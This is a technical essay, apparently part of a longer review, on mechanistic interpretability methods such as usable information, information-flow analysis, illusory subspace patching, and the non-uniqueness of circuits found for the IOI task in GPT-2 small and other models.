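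The decomposition also supports the complaint about heads. One head in layer 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so it would usually be called a previous-token head. But the behaviour comes largely from one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that span most of the heads in the layer. Ablating that query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating others had very little effect. These heads seem to read mostly different parts of the residual stream. They may do so because together they can carry more information than one head could, which would make the channel wider than any single head, but the evidence for this is weak.

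Smaller parts remove some of the ambiguity about channels. Each subcomponent reads from one direction and writes to one direction, so we no longer have to ask which of a head's many dimensions carries the result. The link between a subcomponent that writes to the stream and one that reads from it depends on the angle between their two directions and the strength of the signal. But subcircuits and channels are still distinct units. A list of the 150 subcomponents that predict "her" doesn't show what passes between them, and Braun and colleagues still have to draw edges and interpret them.

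Braun and colleagues also used the decomposition to edit the model. They took a subcomponent that activates on the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed only its writing direction so that the model would produce a surprised face. The edit worked, with limited effects on other text, but conventional fine-tuning with 947 examples did better. They had also deliberately chosen a behaviour that a few specialised subcomponents seemed to handle.

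## Does information that is present count as information that is used?

When researchers say that part of a network carries information, they may mean that someone could work out that information from the values in that part, or that the network's behaviour depends on it. The first can be true without the second. In Anthropic's experiment with the Spanish passage, "Spanish" was present in the J-lens for both tasks, but the network's behaviour depended on it in only one.

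One response is that finding a message on a connection explains nothing until an intervention shows that the network uses it. This standard would rule out much of the evidence for channels in the statistical sense, which comes from observation alone. The case for it depends on how badly observation misleads and whether interventions are more reliable.

### Information that no reader can use

Mutual information is a poor guide to whether a network uses information, because it measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn. The values in every layer are a function of the prompt, so by the data processing inequality they can't have more mutual information with the correct answer than the prompt itself does. In the IOI task, the prompt already determines that the answer is "Mary", so the 12 layers of GPT-2 small can only preserve that information or lose it. A layer can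 also preserve all the information in a form that later components can't use, as in Erik Jenner's random network.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, compare this to intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are of little use to anyone who can't do that. Their remedy is to specify what the observer can do. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of prediction rules, such as all linear classifiers. Each rule $f$ takes a signal $X$, or no signal at all (written $\varnothing$), and gives probabilities for the message $Y$. The uncertainty that remains is the average loss of the best rule in the family:

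$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

The usable information is the improvement that comes from having the signal:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

Suppose $Y$ is a fair coin flip. Without $X$, the best rule gives each side 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. If the best rule in $\mathcal{V}$ can use $X$ to give one side 90%, and that side comes up 90% of the time, the loss falls to 0.47 bits, so $X$ contains 0.53 bits of usable information. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every possible rule, usable information is the same as mutual information.

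With a narrower family, computation can create usable information. Decrypting a message adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it helps a reader who only understands plain text. Usable information therefore describes what a network's layers achieve better than mutual information does. It also fits Jenner's suggestion that a random network lacks information in an easily usable form. Unlike mutual information, usable information has a direction, because predicting $Y$ from $X$ can be much easier than the reverse. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures how much usable information a representation offers beyond what another variable already provides.

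The result depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$. Researchers often look for a message by training a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal values as input. A probe measures what the probe can use, which may differ from what the next component can use. In the width-3 example, suppose A writes $(0,0,5)$ when the fact holds and nothing otherwise. A linear probe on the whole stream recovers the fact every time, so one bit is usable. But component B reads along $(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$ and receives 0 in either case. If we restrict $\mathcal{V}$ to rules that take only B's input, the usable information is zero.

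Choosing that second family requires knowing which directions B reads, which we learn from the weights. A potential channel can therefore correct a misleading probe, but it can't show that B uses what it receives.

### A message split between two connections

Choosing the right family for each reader doesn't help if the message is spread over several connections and researchers check them one at a time. In the split-message example from *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, the message $M$ and the random bit $Z$ are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One connection carries $M$ XOR $Z$, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. The other carries $Z$. There are four equally likely cases:

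| $M$ | $Z$ | First connection: $M$ XOR $Z$ | Second connection: $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the first connection carries a 0, the row is either the first or the last, and $M$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true if it carries a 1, so this connection alone gives 0 bits about $M$. The second connection also gives 0 bits, since $Z$ is independent of $M$. But each row has a different pair of values, so the two connections together determine $M$ and give 1 bit. A component that receives both values can recover $M$ by taking their XOR. A linear classifier can't compute XOR, so its usable information is zero even when it receives both values.

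The IOI circuit has a similar structure. Suppose every prompt uses the names Mary and John, and each name is equally likely to come first and equally likely to be repeated. The inhibition heads mainly signal whether the name movers should avoid the first name or the second. The signal "avoid the first" doesn't indicate whether the answer is Mary, because Mary comes first half of the time, but it determines the answer when combined with the order of the names. Someone who looked for the answer in the inhibition signal alone could easily conclude that these heads are irrelevant.

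The paper's definition, called $M$-information flow, allows for such combinations. Let $X(E)$ be what a connection $E$ carries, and let $\mathcal{E}'$ be any set of other connections at the same stage of the computation, including the empty set. $E$ carries information flow about $M$ if, for at least one choice of $\mathcal{E}'$,

$$I\big(M;X(E)\mid X(\mathcal{E}')\big)>0$$

This is the information that $E$ adds once we know what the connections in $\mathcal{E}'$ carry. In the XOR example, the first connection gives 0 bits on its own but 1 bit when we know $Z$, so it counts.

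The definition has to consider every subset of the other connections, because testing only what a connection adds to all the others together fails when there are copies. Suppose that, at the same stage, two connections carry $M$ XOR $Z$ and two carry $Z$. Each connection adds nothing to the other three, so the test would find no flow anywhere, although the message is fully recoverable.

One odd consequence is that the connection carrying $Z$ also has flow about $M$, even if $Z$ comes from a component that never received anything about $M$. The paper calls such a component an orphan. $Z$ and $M$ XOR $Z$ are statistically interchangeable, because each is a fair coin flip independent of $M$ and each reveals $M$ when combined with the other. A measure based only on observing the two connections therefore can't count one and exclude the other.

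Checking every subset soon becomes impractical as the number of connections grows. Thirty connections have about a billion subsets, and the graph that Conmy and colleagues searched for GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Applying the definition to a language model therefore means restricting the search or using an approximation.

### Paths and dead ends

The main reason to accept such a demanding definition is a theorem about paths. If a component's output depends on $M$, then at least one path from the input to that component carries flow about $M$ on every connection.

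The proof is by contradiction. If no such path exists, we can divide the network into two regions, one with the inputs and the other with the output, so that no connection from the first to the second carries any flow. The components just across the boundary then receive nothing that depends on $M$, individually or in combination. Any randomness they add is independent of $M$, so what they send on is too. The same argument applies to each later component, so the output is also independent of $M$, which contradicts the assumption that it depends on $M$.

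The theorem assumes that the message enters only at the start and that researchers can observe every connection. If one component is hidden, the message can pass through it and reappear with no apparent source. This is a serious problem in neuroscience, the framework's original field, and a smaller one in artificial networks, where every value is available.

But the theorem doesn't imply that every connection with flow contributes to the output. Flow isn't conserved, because a component can drop a message it receives, and several components can carry copies of the same message. In one example, a component receives the two halves of a message on separate connections and passes on only one half. Both connections carry flow about the message, yet changing the discarded half would have no effect on the output.

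A deeper problem arises when two components send the same signal to a third. The receiver might use only the first copy, only the second, or a mixture of both. All three possibilities produce the same observations, so distinguishing them requires intervening on one of the copies.

The paths also depend on what the researcher chooses as the message. The paper traces flow through the fast Fourier transform, a standard procedure for splitting a signal into frequencies. When the message determines whether the input is $(0,0,0,0)$ or $(1,0,1,0)$, only one half of the network carries flow. A different pair of inputs produces different paths through the same network. If two messages are correlated, a connection that carries one will also appear to carry the other. A map of information flow therefore depends partly on the test inputs, unlike a map of potential channels.

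### Testing flows by pruning connections

We can't infer how common these failures are in trained networks from the fact that they are possible. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) measured information flows in small networks and then tested whether the flows predicted the effect of removing connections. The question came from research on brain stimulation, where it would help to choose targets from recordings instead of trying each one.

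They followed two messages through each network: the correct label, which the network should predict, and a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, which it should ideally not reveal. They measured bias as how much information the network's prediction gives about the protected attribute.

There were three datasets:

- The synthetic data had three input features, two of them strongly influenced by the protected attribute. The network had one hidden layer of three neurons.
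- The second dataset contained 10,600 records from the 1994 US census. The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the protected attribute was sex. The researchers selected the records so that two thirds of the men had high incomes and two thirds of the women had low incomes. They used the same small network and a larger one with two hidden layers of three neurons.
- The third dataset came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had to distinguish 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s, and the "protected" attribute was whether the digit was odd or even. This network had five hidden layers of six neurons.

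They trained 100 networks for each setup, starting from different random weights. A neuron sends the same output along all its connections, multiplied by different weights. So they calculated the flow for each neuron, taking the largest value over all subsets of other neurons in its layer, and multiplied it by the absolute weight of each outgoing connection. They acknowledge this last step is a heuristic.

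For the synthetic and census data, they estimated information by training classifiers to recover the message from the neurons' activity. A classifier's accuracy sets a lower bound on how much information the neurons contain. These estimates resemble usable information because they depend on what the classifier can extract. For instance, a linear classifier did badly on the synthetic data, where the label depends nonlinearly on the features. The estimated flow conditional on other neurons is the difference between two such lower bounds, so it can be too high or too low.

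The researchers then removed each connection in turn and measured the change in accuracy and bias. A negative correlation in the table means that removing connections with larger flows caused larger drops, as the theory suggests.

| Data and network | Label flow, first layer | Label flow, last layer | Attribute flow, first layer | Attribute flow, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.47 | −0.03 |
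| Census, small | −0.77 | −0.11 | −0.52 | −0.18 |
| Census, larger | −0.57 | −0.04 | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| MNIST | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.04 | +0.12 |

The strongest correlation, −0.77, means that flow accounts for about 59% of the variation in the effect of removing a connection. The relation is much weaker in the last layer. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the two output neurons give the same information and each connection reaches only one of them. On MNIST, the relation nearly disappears. The strongest correlation in any layer was −0.19, and the last value in the table has the wrong sign. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that removing a single connection from a larger network rarely has much effect.

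Weight size could also explain the positive results. Larger weights increase the measured flow by construction, and removing them is likely to matter more whatever information they carry. The paper doesn't compare flow with weight size alone, so it's unclear how much of the correlation comes from the information.

A second experiment avoids part of this problem by comparing two messages on the same connections. The researchers gradually weakened the neurons or connections with the highest ratio of attribute flow to label flow. On the synthetic data, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points while accuracy fell by only 2. When they used the opposite ratio, accuracy eventually fell and bias rose. In the small census network, weakening parts at random gave results in between. The method also worked on MNIST, although the researchers had to weaken more of the network. Flows can therefore help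 researchers choose a group of parts to weaken, even when they provide little information about any single connection.

Venkatesh and colleagues also give two reasons why no general guarantee is possible. A neuron may contain a lot of information about the protected attribute, but if all its outgoing weights are zero, removing it changes nothing. Multiplying flow by weight fixes this case, but not the case where the next neuron's outgoing weights are all zero instead.

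The second case is a gate. Suppose a neuron receives a fair bit $M$ plus a control signal $W$, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. $W$ is independent of $M$ and is equally often 0 or −2. When $W$ is 0, the output equals $M$, and when $W$ is −2, the output is always 0. The output has 0.31 bits of information about $M$. Removing the control signal raises this to the full 1 bit, even though the connection carrying $W$ has no flow about $M$, including when we take the other input into account. So a map of where a message travels can leave out the components that control whether it gets through.

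Mahon and Venkatesh (2023), in *Information Flows Reveal Computational Mechanisms of RNNs in Contextual Decision-making*, extended the approach to a recurrent network, which updates its internal state step by step. They trained it on a task in which the context determines the appropriate response. They report that the flows showed that individual units specialise and how information about the context influences the choice. The flows also predicted how interventions would change the network's behaviour. These results are encouraging, but they come from a workshop paper about one task and don't resolve the doubts that the MNIST results raise about larger networks.

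### Patching a route the model doesn't use

If observation is an uncertain guide, the obvious alternative is to intervene on the suspected channel directly. Many researchers do this by patching a single direction instead of a whole component. Let $x$ be a component's activity on the prompt we copy from, $y$ its activity on the prompt we copy into, and $v$ a direction of length 1. The patched activity is

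$$y'=y+(v^\top x-v^\top y)\,v$$

The patch gives $y$ the same value as $x$ along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that the model can then behave as if the message had changed even when $v$ does not carry the message.

The illusion requires two directions at right angles to each other. Call the first one $u$. It differs between the two prompts, but nothing later in the network reads it, so it is causally disconnected. Call the second one $w$. The network would respond to a change along $w$, but $w$ has the same value on both prompts, so it is dormant. Neither is a channel for the message. Now take the direction halfway between them, $v=(u+w)/\sqrt{2}$. Because the prompts differ only along $u$, the patch works out to

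$$y'=y+\tfrac12\,(u^\top x-u^\top y)\,(u+w)$$

Half of the difference along $u$ now also appears along $w$, where the rest of the network can read it. The patch has created a signal that neither prompt produces.

We can see this in the width-3 example. A writes $(0,0,5)$ when the fact holds, B reads along $(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$, and B fires only if it receives more than 2. B normally receives 0 whether or not the fact holds. The third axis is disconnected, and B's reading direction is dormant. If we patch along the direction halfway between them, from an input where the fact holds to one where it doesn't, the stream becomes

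$$2.5\times(0.8,\,0.6,\,1)=(2,\,1.5,\,2.5)$$

B now receives $0.8\times2+0.6\times1.5=2.5$ and fires. Patching A's whole output instead gives $(0,0,5)$, from which B still receives 0. The first result alone would therefore be misleading evidence that A passes information about the fact to B.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch along one direction can't be longer than the natural difference between the two activations, so the size of the change can't serve as a warning sign. Here the patch has a length of about 3.5, compared with 5 for the whole difference.

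Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the IOI task. They used gradient descent to search an MLP layer's neuron activations for a direction that would change the model's answer when patched. One such direction seemed to encode the position of the names, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified. According to results quoted in *Whose Effect Is It?*, patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. The 46.7% reduction still leaves the right name ahead on average, but it is large enough to be mistaken for evidence that the model uses this direction.

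MLP layers are especially prone to this because they have far more neurons than output dimensions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons that write to a 768-dimensional stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on anything later. If the layer sits between two components that pass information through the stream, some of those dimensions will probably correlate with that information. Makelov and colleagues expect most such layers to contain an illusory direction, and a search that rewards any direction with a causal effect can easily find one.

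The same mathematics may explain why, in earlier work, a small, rank-one change to a layer's weights could edit a fact in a language model even when the fact didn't seem to be stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit. Either change can create a route through a layer that didn't previously use the fact, so a successful edit isn't good evidence of where the model stored the fact.

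They don't reject patching altogether. In the same task, they found another direction that encodes position, and confirmed it with experiments that tested the mechanism and not only the model's final answers. They also argue that patching the residual stream is less risky than patching the neurons inside an MLP, where many dimensions are disconnected.

As a check, we can remove the part of $v$ that no later component reads and patch along the rest. In the toy case only $w$ remains, and patching along it has no effect because the value along $w$ is the same on both inputs. If A had written $(2,0,5)$, patching along $w$ would have sent 1.6 to B, the same value A normally sends.

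### Whether the illusion is an illusion

In a 2024 reply cited in *Whose Effect Is It?*, Wu and colleagues dispute the word "illusion" and argue that such effects can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues themselves describe an equivalent way to view the mathematics that makes this position easier to understand.

We can also describe the activity using the directions $v=(u+w)/\sqrt2$ and $v'=(u-w)/\sqrt2$ instead of $u$ and $w$. In the toy case, A's output then has two equal parts. The part along $v$ sends 2.5 to B and the part along $v'$ sends −2.5, so B receives 0. On this description, both signals are active and cancel each other, so nothing is dormant. The patch reveals one signal by changing it without changing the other.

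Both descriptions give the same number for every possible input to B, so measuring B's input cannot distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues find the second implausible because it would mean that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components contains a pair of signals that cancel perfectly, which would be strange for training to produce.

I would separate the question of what a patch can make the model do from the question of how the model produced its answer. Wu and colleagues' position is reasonable on the first question, because the change in behaviour is real and someone who wants to steer the model can use it. A direction that is dormant on one set of prompts may also become active on others. The objection holds on the second question, because if no message from A reaches B on the prompts under study, A's output doesn't explain what B does on them, whichever axes we choose.

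Comparing the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole component helps, but it doesn't settle individual cases. In the IOI experiments, the direction that Makelov and colleagues confirmed by other means also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same site. Other signals in a component can partly offset a genuine one, so a gap between the two results is worth investigating but doesn't prove an illusion.

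*Talking Heads* found its channels by comparing the weights of attention heads, and these channels are less exposed to this problem. The researchers chose directions that matched what the name mover reads, rather than searching for whichever direction changed the answer most. This leaves less room for a large disconnected part. Their steering experiment is still open to the general worry, because they wrote signals of their own choosing into the stream. It shows that the name mover responds to such signals, but not how much it depends on them when the model runs normally.

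Their weight edits are better evidence of use because they remove a signal that an inhibition head normally writes, rather than adding one along a dormant direction. They measured the effect on the name mover's attention, so the result doesn't show how many of the model's answers depend on the channel. The result may also understate the channel's importance, since other heads, or other directions from the same head, can supply the information when one source is removed.

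## Do the methods pick out one subcircuit or one set of channels?

Even if an experiment shows that a network's behaviour depends on one set of parts, a different set might have passed the same test. In 2024 it still seemed reasonable to hope that stricter tests would narrow the choice. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) acknowledged that many subcircuits can reproduce a model's behaviour on a task, but suggested that a subcircuit that is both faithful and complete "should be relatively unique".

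Even in very small networks, the methods can find more than one subcircuit or set of channels. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean (true-or-false) functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found more than one explanation in every case. Several subcircuits reproduced the network's behaviour, and a single subcircuit could have several interpretations. The same problem applied to channels, since one algorithm could match several different subspaces of the same network.

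### Two subcircuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. Their search method gives each edge a trainable switch and sets the switched-off edges to zero. It rewards subcircuits that perform the task with few edges, and it also requires the rest of the network to fail without them. Once they had one subcircuit $R$, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

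$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the full graph, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the switch on edge $e$ is turned on.

The two subcircuits have 1,158 and 1,289 of the graph's roughly 32,500 edges, and each scores the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. They share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is about twice the chance level, even though the penalty discouraged overlap. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe it as close to chance.

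It's less clear that the two subcircuits are separate mechanisms. Removing either one's edges from the full model lowers the model's accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. But the second subcircuit can do the task alone, and removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place, so if the two were independent, the model should still have been able to do the task. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both, or the edges that belong to neither disrupt the second subcircuit once the first is gone.

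Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times. The subcircuits had 929 edges on average, and only 11 edges appeared in all 20, which they take as evidence against a common core. I read it as evidence for one. If each run had picked 3% of the edges at random, almost certainly no edge would have appeared in all 20. Those 11 edges are also enough to select the right name more than 90% of the time with everything else set to zero.

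Chen and colleagues searched within the 11 and found three edges that still reach 86.7%. They form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. In the IOI circuit, that head is one of two that lower the score of the names they attend to. With its query and key inputs set to zero, it should spread its attention evenly over the prompt. It would then lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than the score of "Mary", which occurs once. That would be enough to do the task by counting names, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the intact model relies mainly on a signal about position. If this explanation is right, the three edges are a shortcut that works under zero ablation and tell us little about the model's usual method.

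Chen and colleagues also argue that none of the three edges is essential. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduces it to about 31%. When they banned all three edges from the search, it found no subcircuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. It did find good ones when they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched each half separately. But within each half the answer is always in the same position, so a subcircuit could succeed by copying the name in that position, without detecting that a name was repeated. The split may have made the task easier, in which case it doesn't show that a subcircuit can do the original task without the three edges.

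### Looser tests have more answers

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many subcircuits. Suppose that, near the model's normal operation, each edge adds a fixed amount to each output score. A subcircuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' contributions. There are about 30 million ways to choose 10 edges out of 30. If we test each choice on two prompts and round each result to one of 1,000 levels, there are only a million possible outcomes, so some choices must give the same rounded results. When the right answer scores far enough above the others, the rounding doesn't affect accuracy.

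With five prompts there are $10^{15}$ possible outcomes, and the guarantee no longer holds. A real model has many more edges, so the guarantee covers more prompts, but adding enough of them still removes it. The counting argument also guarantees only that two different choices match, and these might differ by a single edge. The theorem about subcircuits with little overlap assumes that a matching pair of them exists, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

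One of these experiments shows that the overlap between runs depends on how strict the test is. Chen and colleagues ran edge pruning, the optimisation method from Bhaskar and colleagues, with two different goals. The least similar pair of runs shared 6.4% of their edges when a subcircuit only had to get the IOI answer right, and 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues suspect that the stricter goal keeps edges that have little to do with the task. They may be right, but the stricter goal also removes subcircuits that get the right answer in a way the model doesn't.

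The other standard methods were unstable too. ACDC, the automated patching search, found different subcircuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it visited the heads in each layer. These subcircuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every run. Edge attribution patching selected different edges when only the names in the prompts changed.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the usual requirements for a subcircuit into formal statistical tests. They measure how well a subcircuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it contains anything unnecessary. Of the six published circuits tested, the synthetic ones, which researchers had hard-coded into a model, fit the ideal, so the tests can recognise a clean subcircuit when there is one. The circuits discovered in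 trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. None of the tests directly checks whether another subcircuit would do as well, although strict localisation would rule out a completely separate one.

### What happens to the rest of the network

A subcircuit's score also depends on what researchers do with everything outside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that this choice partly defines the task. On IOI, zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so the subcircuit has to include the mechanism that supplies it. Mean ablation over similar prompts leaves this information in place, so the subcircuit only has to choose between the names. Neither ablation is the correct test in general, but it's misleading to grade an automated method that uses one by its overlap with a "ground truth" circuit that someone found with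 the other.

When Chen and colleagues switched from patching to zero ablation at the same threshold, ACDC's subcircuits for IOI grew from 353 edges to about 2,200.

Researchers also have to decide how much of a selected component to keep. Suppose a subcircuit contains an edge from head A to head B. In a strict test, A's real output reaches only B. In a more generous test, it reaches every later component that reads from A, including those the search rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two tests on the same sets of edges in five Pythia models. Accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher on the generous test. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, a set of edges that scored 12% on the strict test scored about 97% on the generous one. A circuit published as a list of heads usually gets the generous test, so its score is weak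 evidence about whether the edges between the heads are right.

### Different subcircuits with the same job

Makou and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether different-looking subcircuits do different things. They used a copying task made of random words. The model is given five words followed by a target word, then ten distracting words, then the first five again, and has to supply the target. The rule is always the same, but they drew the words from four bands, from rare to very common in the models' training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each model, which gave 75 subcircuits.

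The subcircuits seemed to be specialised. In the four larger models, the subcircuits for rarer words were bigger. In all five models, two subcircuits for the same band shared slightly more edges than two for different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands.

To test this, Makou and colleagues started from the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. They then compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the others:

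$$\text{transfer efficiency}=\frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}$$

A value near 0% would mean that the added edges were specialised, and a value of 100% that they helped everywhere equally. The results ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest. Edges that ACDC had selected only for rare words helped with common words nearly as much. Only 1 to 2% of these band-specific edges appeared in all three runs for their band. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. The ablation method also matters here. With mean ablation, the largest model's figure fell to 66%, although the difference between own and other bands was no longer statistically significant.

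To check that the method could detect specialisation, they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy from the prompt after one cue and use a memorised table after another. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. The subcircuits for the two rules shared 21% of their edges, and transfer efficiency was about −6%. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as clearly separated as these.

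These results also help explain Chen and colleagues' missing core. In the largest Pythia model, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full subcircuit's accuracy, but those found in at least three recovered about 99%. Requiring an edge to appear in every run can hide a shared core, especially over 20 runs. An edge that each run selects with 80% probability has only about a 1% chance of appearing in all 20. It would be useful to know how well the edges shared by most of Chen and colleagues' subcircuits perform. But their search deliberately made the subcircuits differ, while Makou and colleagues measured what an ordinary search tends to find. A model can have a core that most searches return and still allow unusual subcircuits that avoid much of it.

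Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for the variation: the search may be unstable, several minimal subgraphs may be equally good, or the model may have several independent pathways. Their evidence supports the first two. Establishing the third would require ablating several subcircuits separately and together. Their method also keeps or removes each edge for all token positions at once, so it could miss specialisation that depends on position or on the features inside a component.

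### One subcircuit with several jobs

The opposite mistake is to find one subcircuit and assume it is one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) produced this mistake on purpose in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They combined addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which a model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them. They searched for a single subcircuit in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B and measured its faithfulness on a scale where the full model scores 1 and the model with everything ablated scores 0.

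| Prompts used to find the subcircuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding subcircuits fail on each other's task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet the search on mixed prompts returned one subcircuit that scores well on both. It shares about 15% of its edges with only the addition subcircuit, 55% with only the entity-binding one and 28% with both. One could not tell from its faithfulness scores that it combines two mechanisms.

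Prompts for a single task can be unintentionally mixed in the same way. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing features such as the number of people or the sentence structure, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's subcircuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two subcircuits did, and in 7, neither did. On entity binding in a Qwen model, the subcircuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

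Transfer in one direction is hard to interpret because one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. Subcircuit size can also matter. Makou and colleagues think it explains why their subcircuits for rare words, which were larger, transferred better to common words than vice versa. Rai and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges in each case, so size is less likely to explain their results.

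Edge overlap isn't enough to tell whether two subcircuits are interchangeable either. The seven pairs that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 45%, compared with 37% between largely interchangeable subcircuits in the largest Pythia model. The two studies used different models and search methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a researcher who saw only the diagrams could easily misjudge both cases.

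Rai and colleagues address this by grouping the prompts before searching. They score every edge on each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find a separate subcircuit for each cluster. These subcircuits had distinct patterns of faithfulness, and the method needed no labels for the variants. Franco and colleagues found similar families of IOI prompts by tracing signals. Rai and colleagues treat their clusters as hypotheses, which seems wise because unstable edge scores could also produce clusters.

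There may be no sharp boundary between shared and separate mechanisms. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies a model's tendency to favour words that have already appeared in its prompt, across several types of relation between words. It divides the attention heads involved into those that matter generally, for a family of relations, or for one subtype. The general heads had the largest effect, but ablating a mixture of 40 general heads, 20 family heads and 20 subtype heads worked slightly better than ablating 80 of any one kind. A yes-or-no answer to whether two relations use the same subcircuit would therefore leave out how much they share.

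### Components that matter only after damage

Searches can also miss components that contribute little until others fail. The IOI circuit has eight such backup heads, and in 2023 McGrath and colleagues described a similar "hydra effect", in which other components compensate for the loss of an important one.

Some of this compensation comes from heads that were already active. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the recovery after the three name movers are ablated to the two heads that normally lower the names' scores. Once the name movers are gone, these heads attend less to the names and so lower their scores less. The backup heads instead attend more to the right name and raise its score, so calling both effects "redundancy" doesn't explain how either one works.

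*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds the backup heads by removing the three name movers and ranking every other head by how much more its removal matters than it did in the intact model. The ranking's score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance. This method scores 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ablating one head at a time in the intact model.

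This works well when researchers already know which heads to remove first. Otherwise, they have 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three to try in GPT-2 small. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't determine whether a backup head belongs to the subcircuit, because the backup head matters for predicting what happens after damage but matters little for explaining the model's normal answer.

Testing pairs can also reveal other relationships. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. Ablating two first-layer heads one at a time lowered the model's score by a total of 2.24, but ablating both at once lowered it by only 0.73. The study calls the two heads redundant. But if each head could stand in for the other, we would expect removing one to do little damage and removing both to do a lot.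 The results fit better with two heads that each supply part of one signal, where either part alone is useless or even misleading.

### Methods for finding channels

Channel methods avoid some of these problems because they don't have to decide which components are members of a subcircuit. They have to make other choices, and the composition score is a good example because it depends on how strongly each component uses each direction. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) proposes an alternative that ignores strength. It finds the closest pair of directions in the writer's and reader's subspaces, then the closest pair at right angles to those, and so on. If $\theta_i$ are the angles between the paired directions, the projection kernel is

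$$\mathrm{PK}=\sum_i\cos^2\theta_i$$

For two heads in GPT-2 small, this runs from 0, when the subspaces are at right angles, to 64, when they are identical.

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose a writer in a stream of width 3 uses the first axis with strength 3 and the second with strength 1. Reader P uses the first and third axes equally, while reader Q uses the first with strength 1 and the second with strength 3.

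| | Squared composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Writer to P | 0.45 | 1 |
| Writer to Q | 0.18 | 2 |

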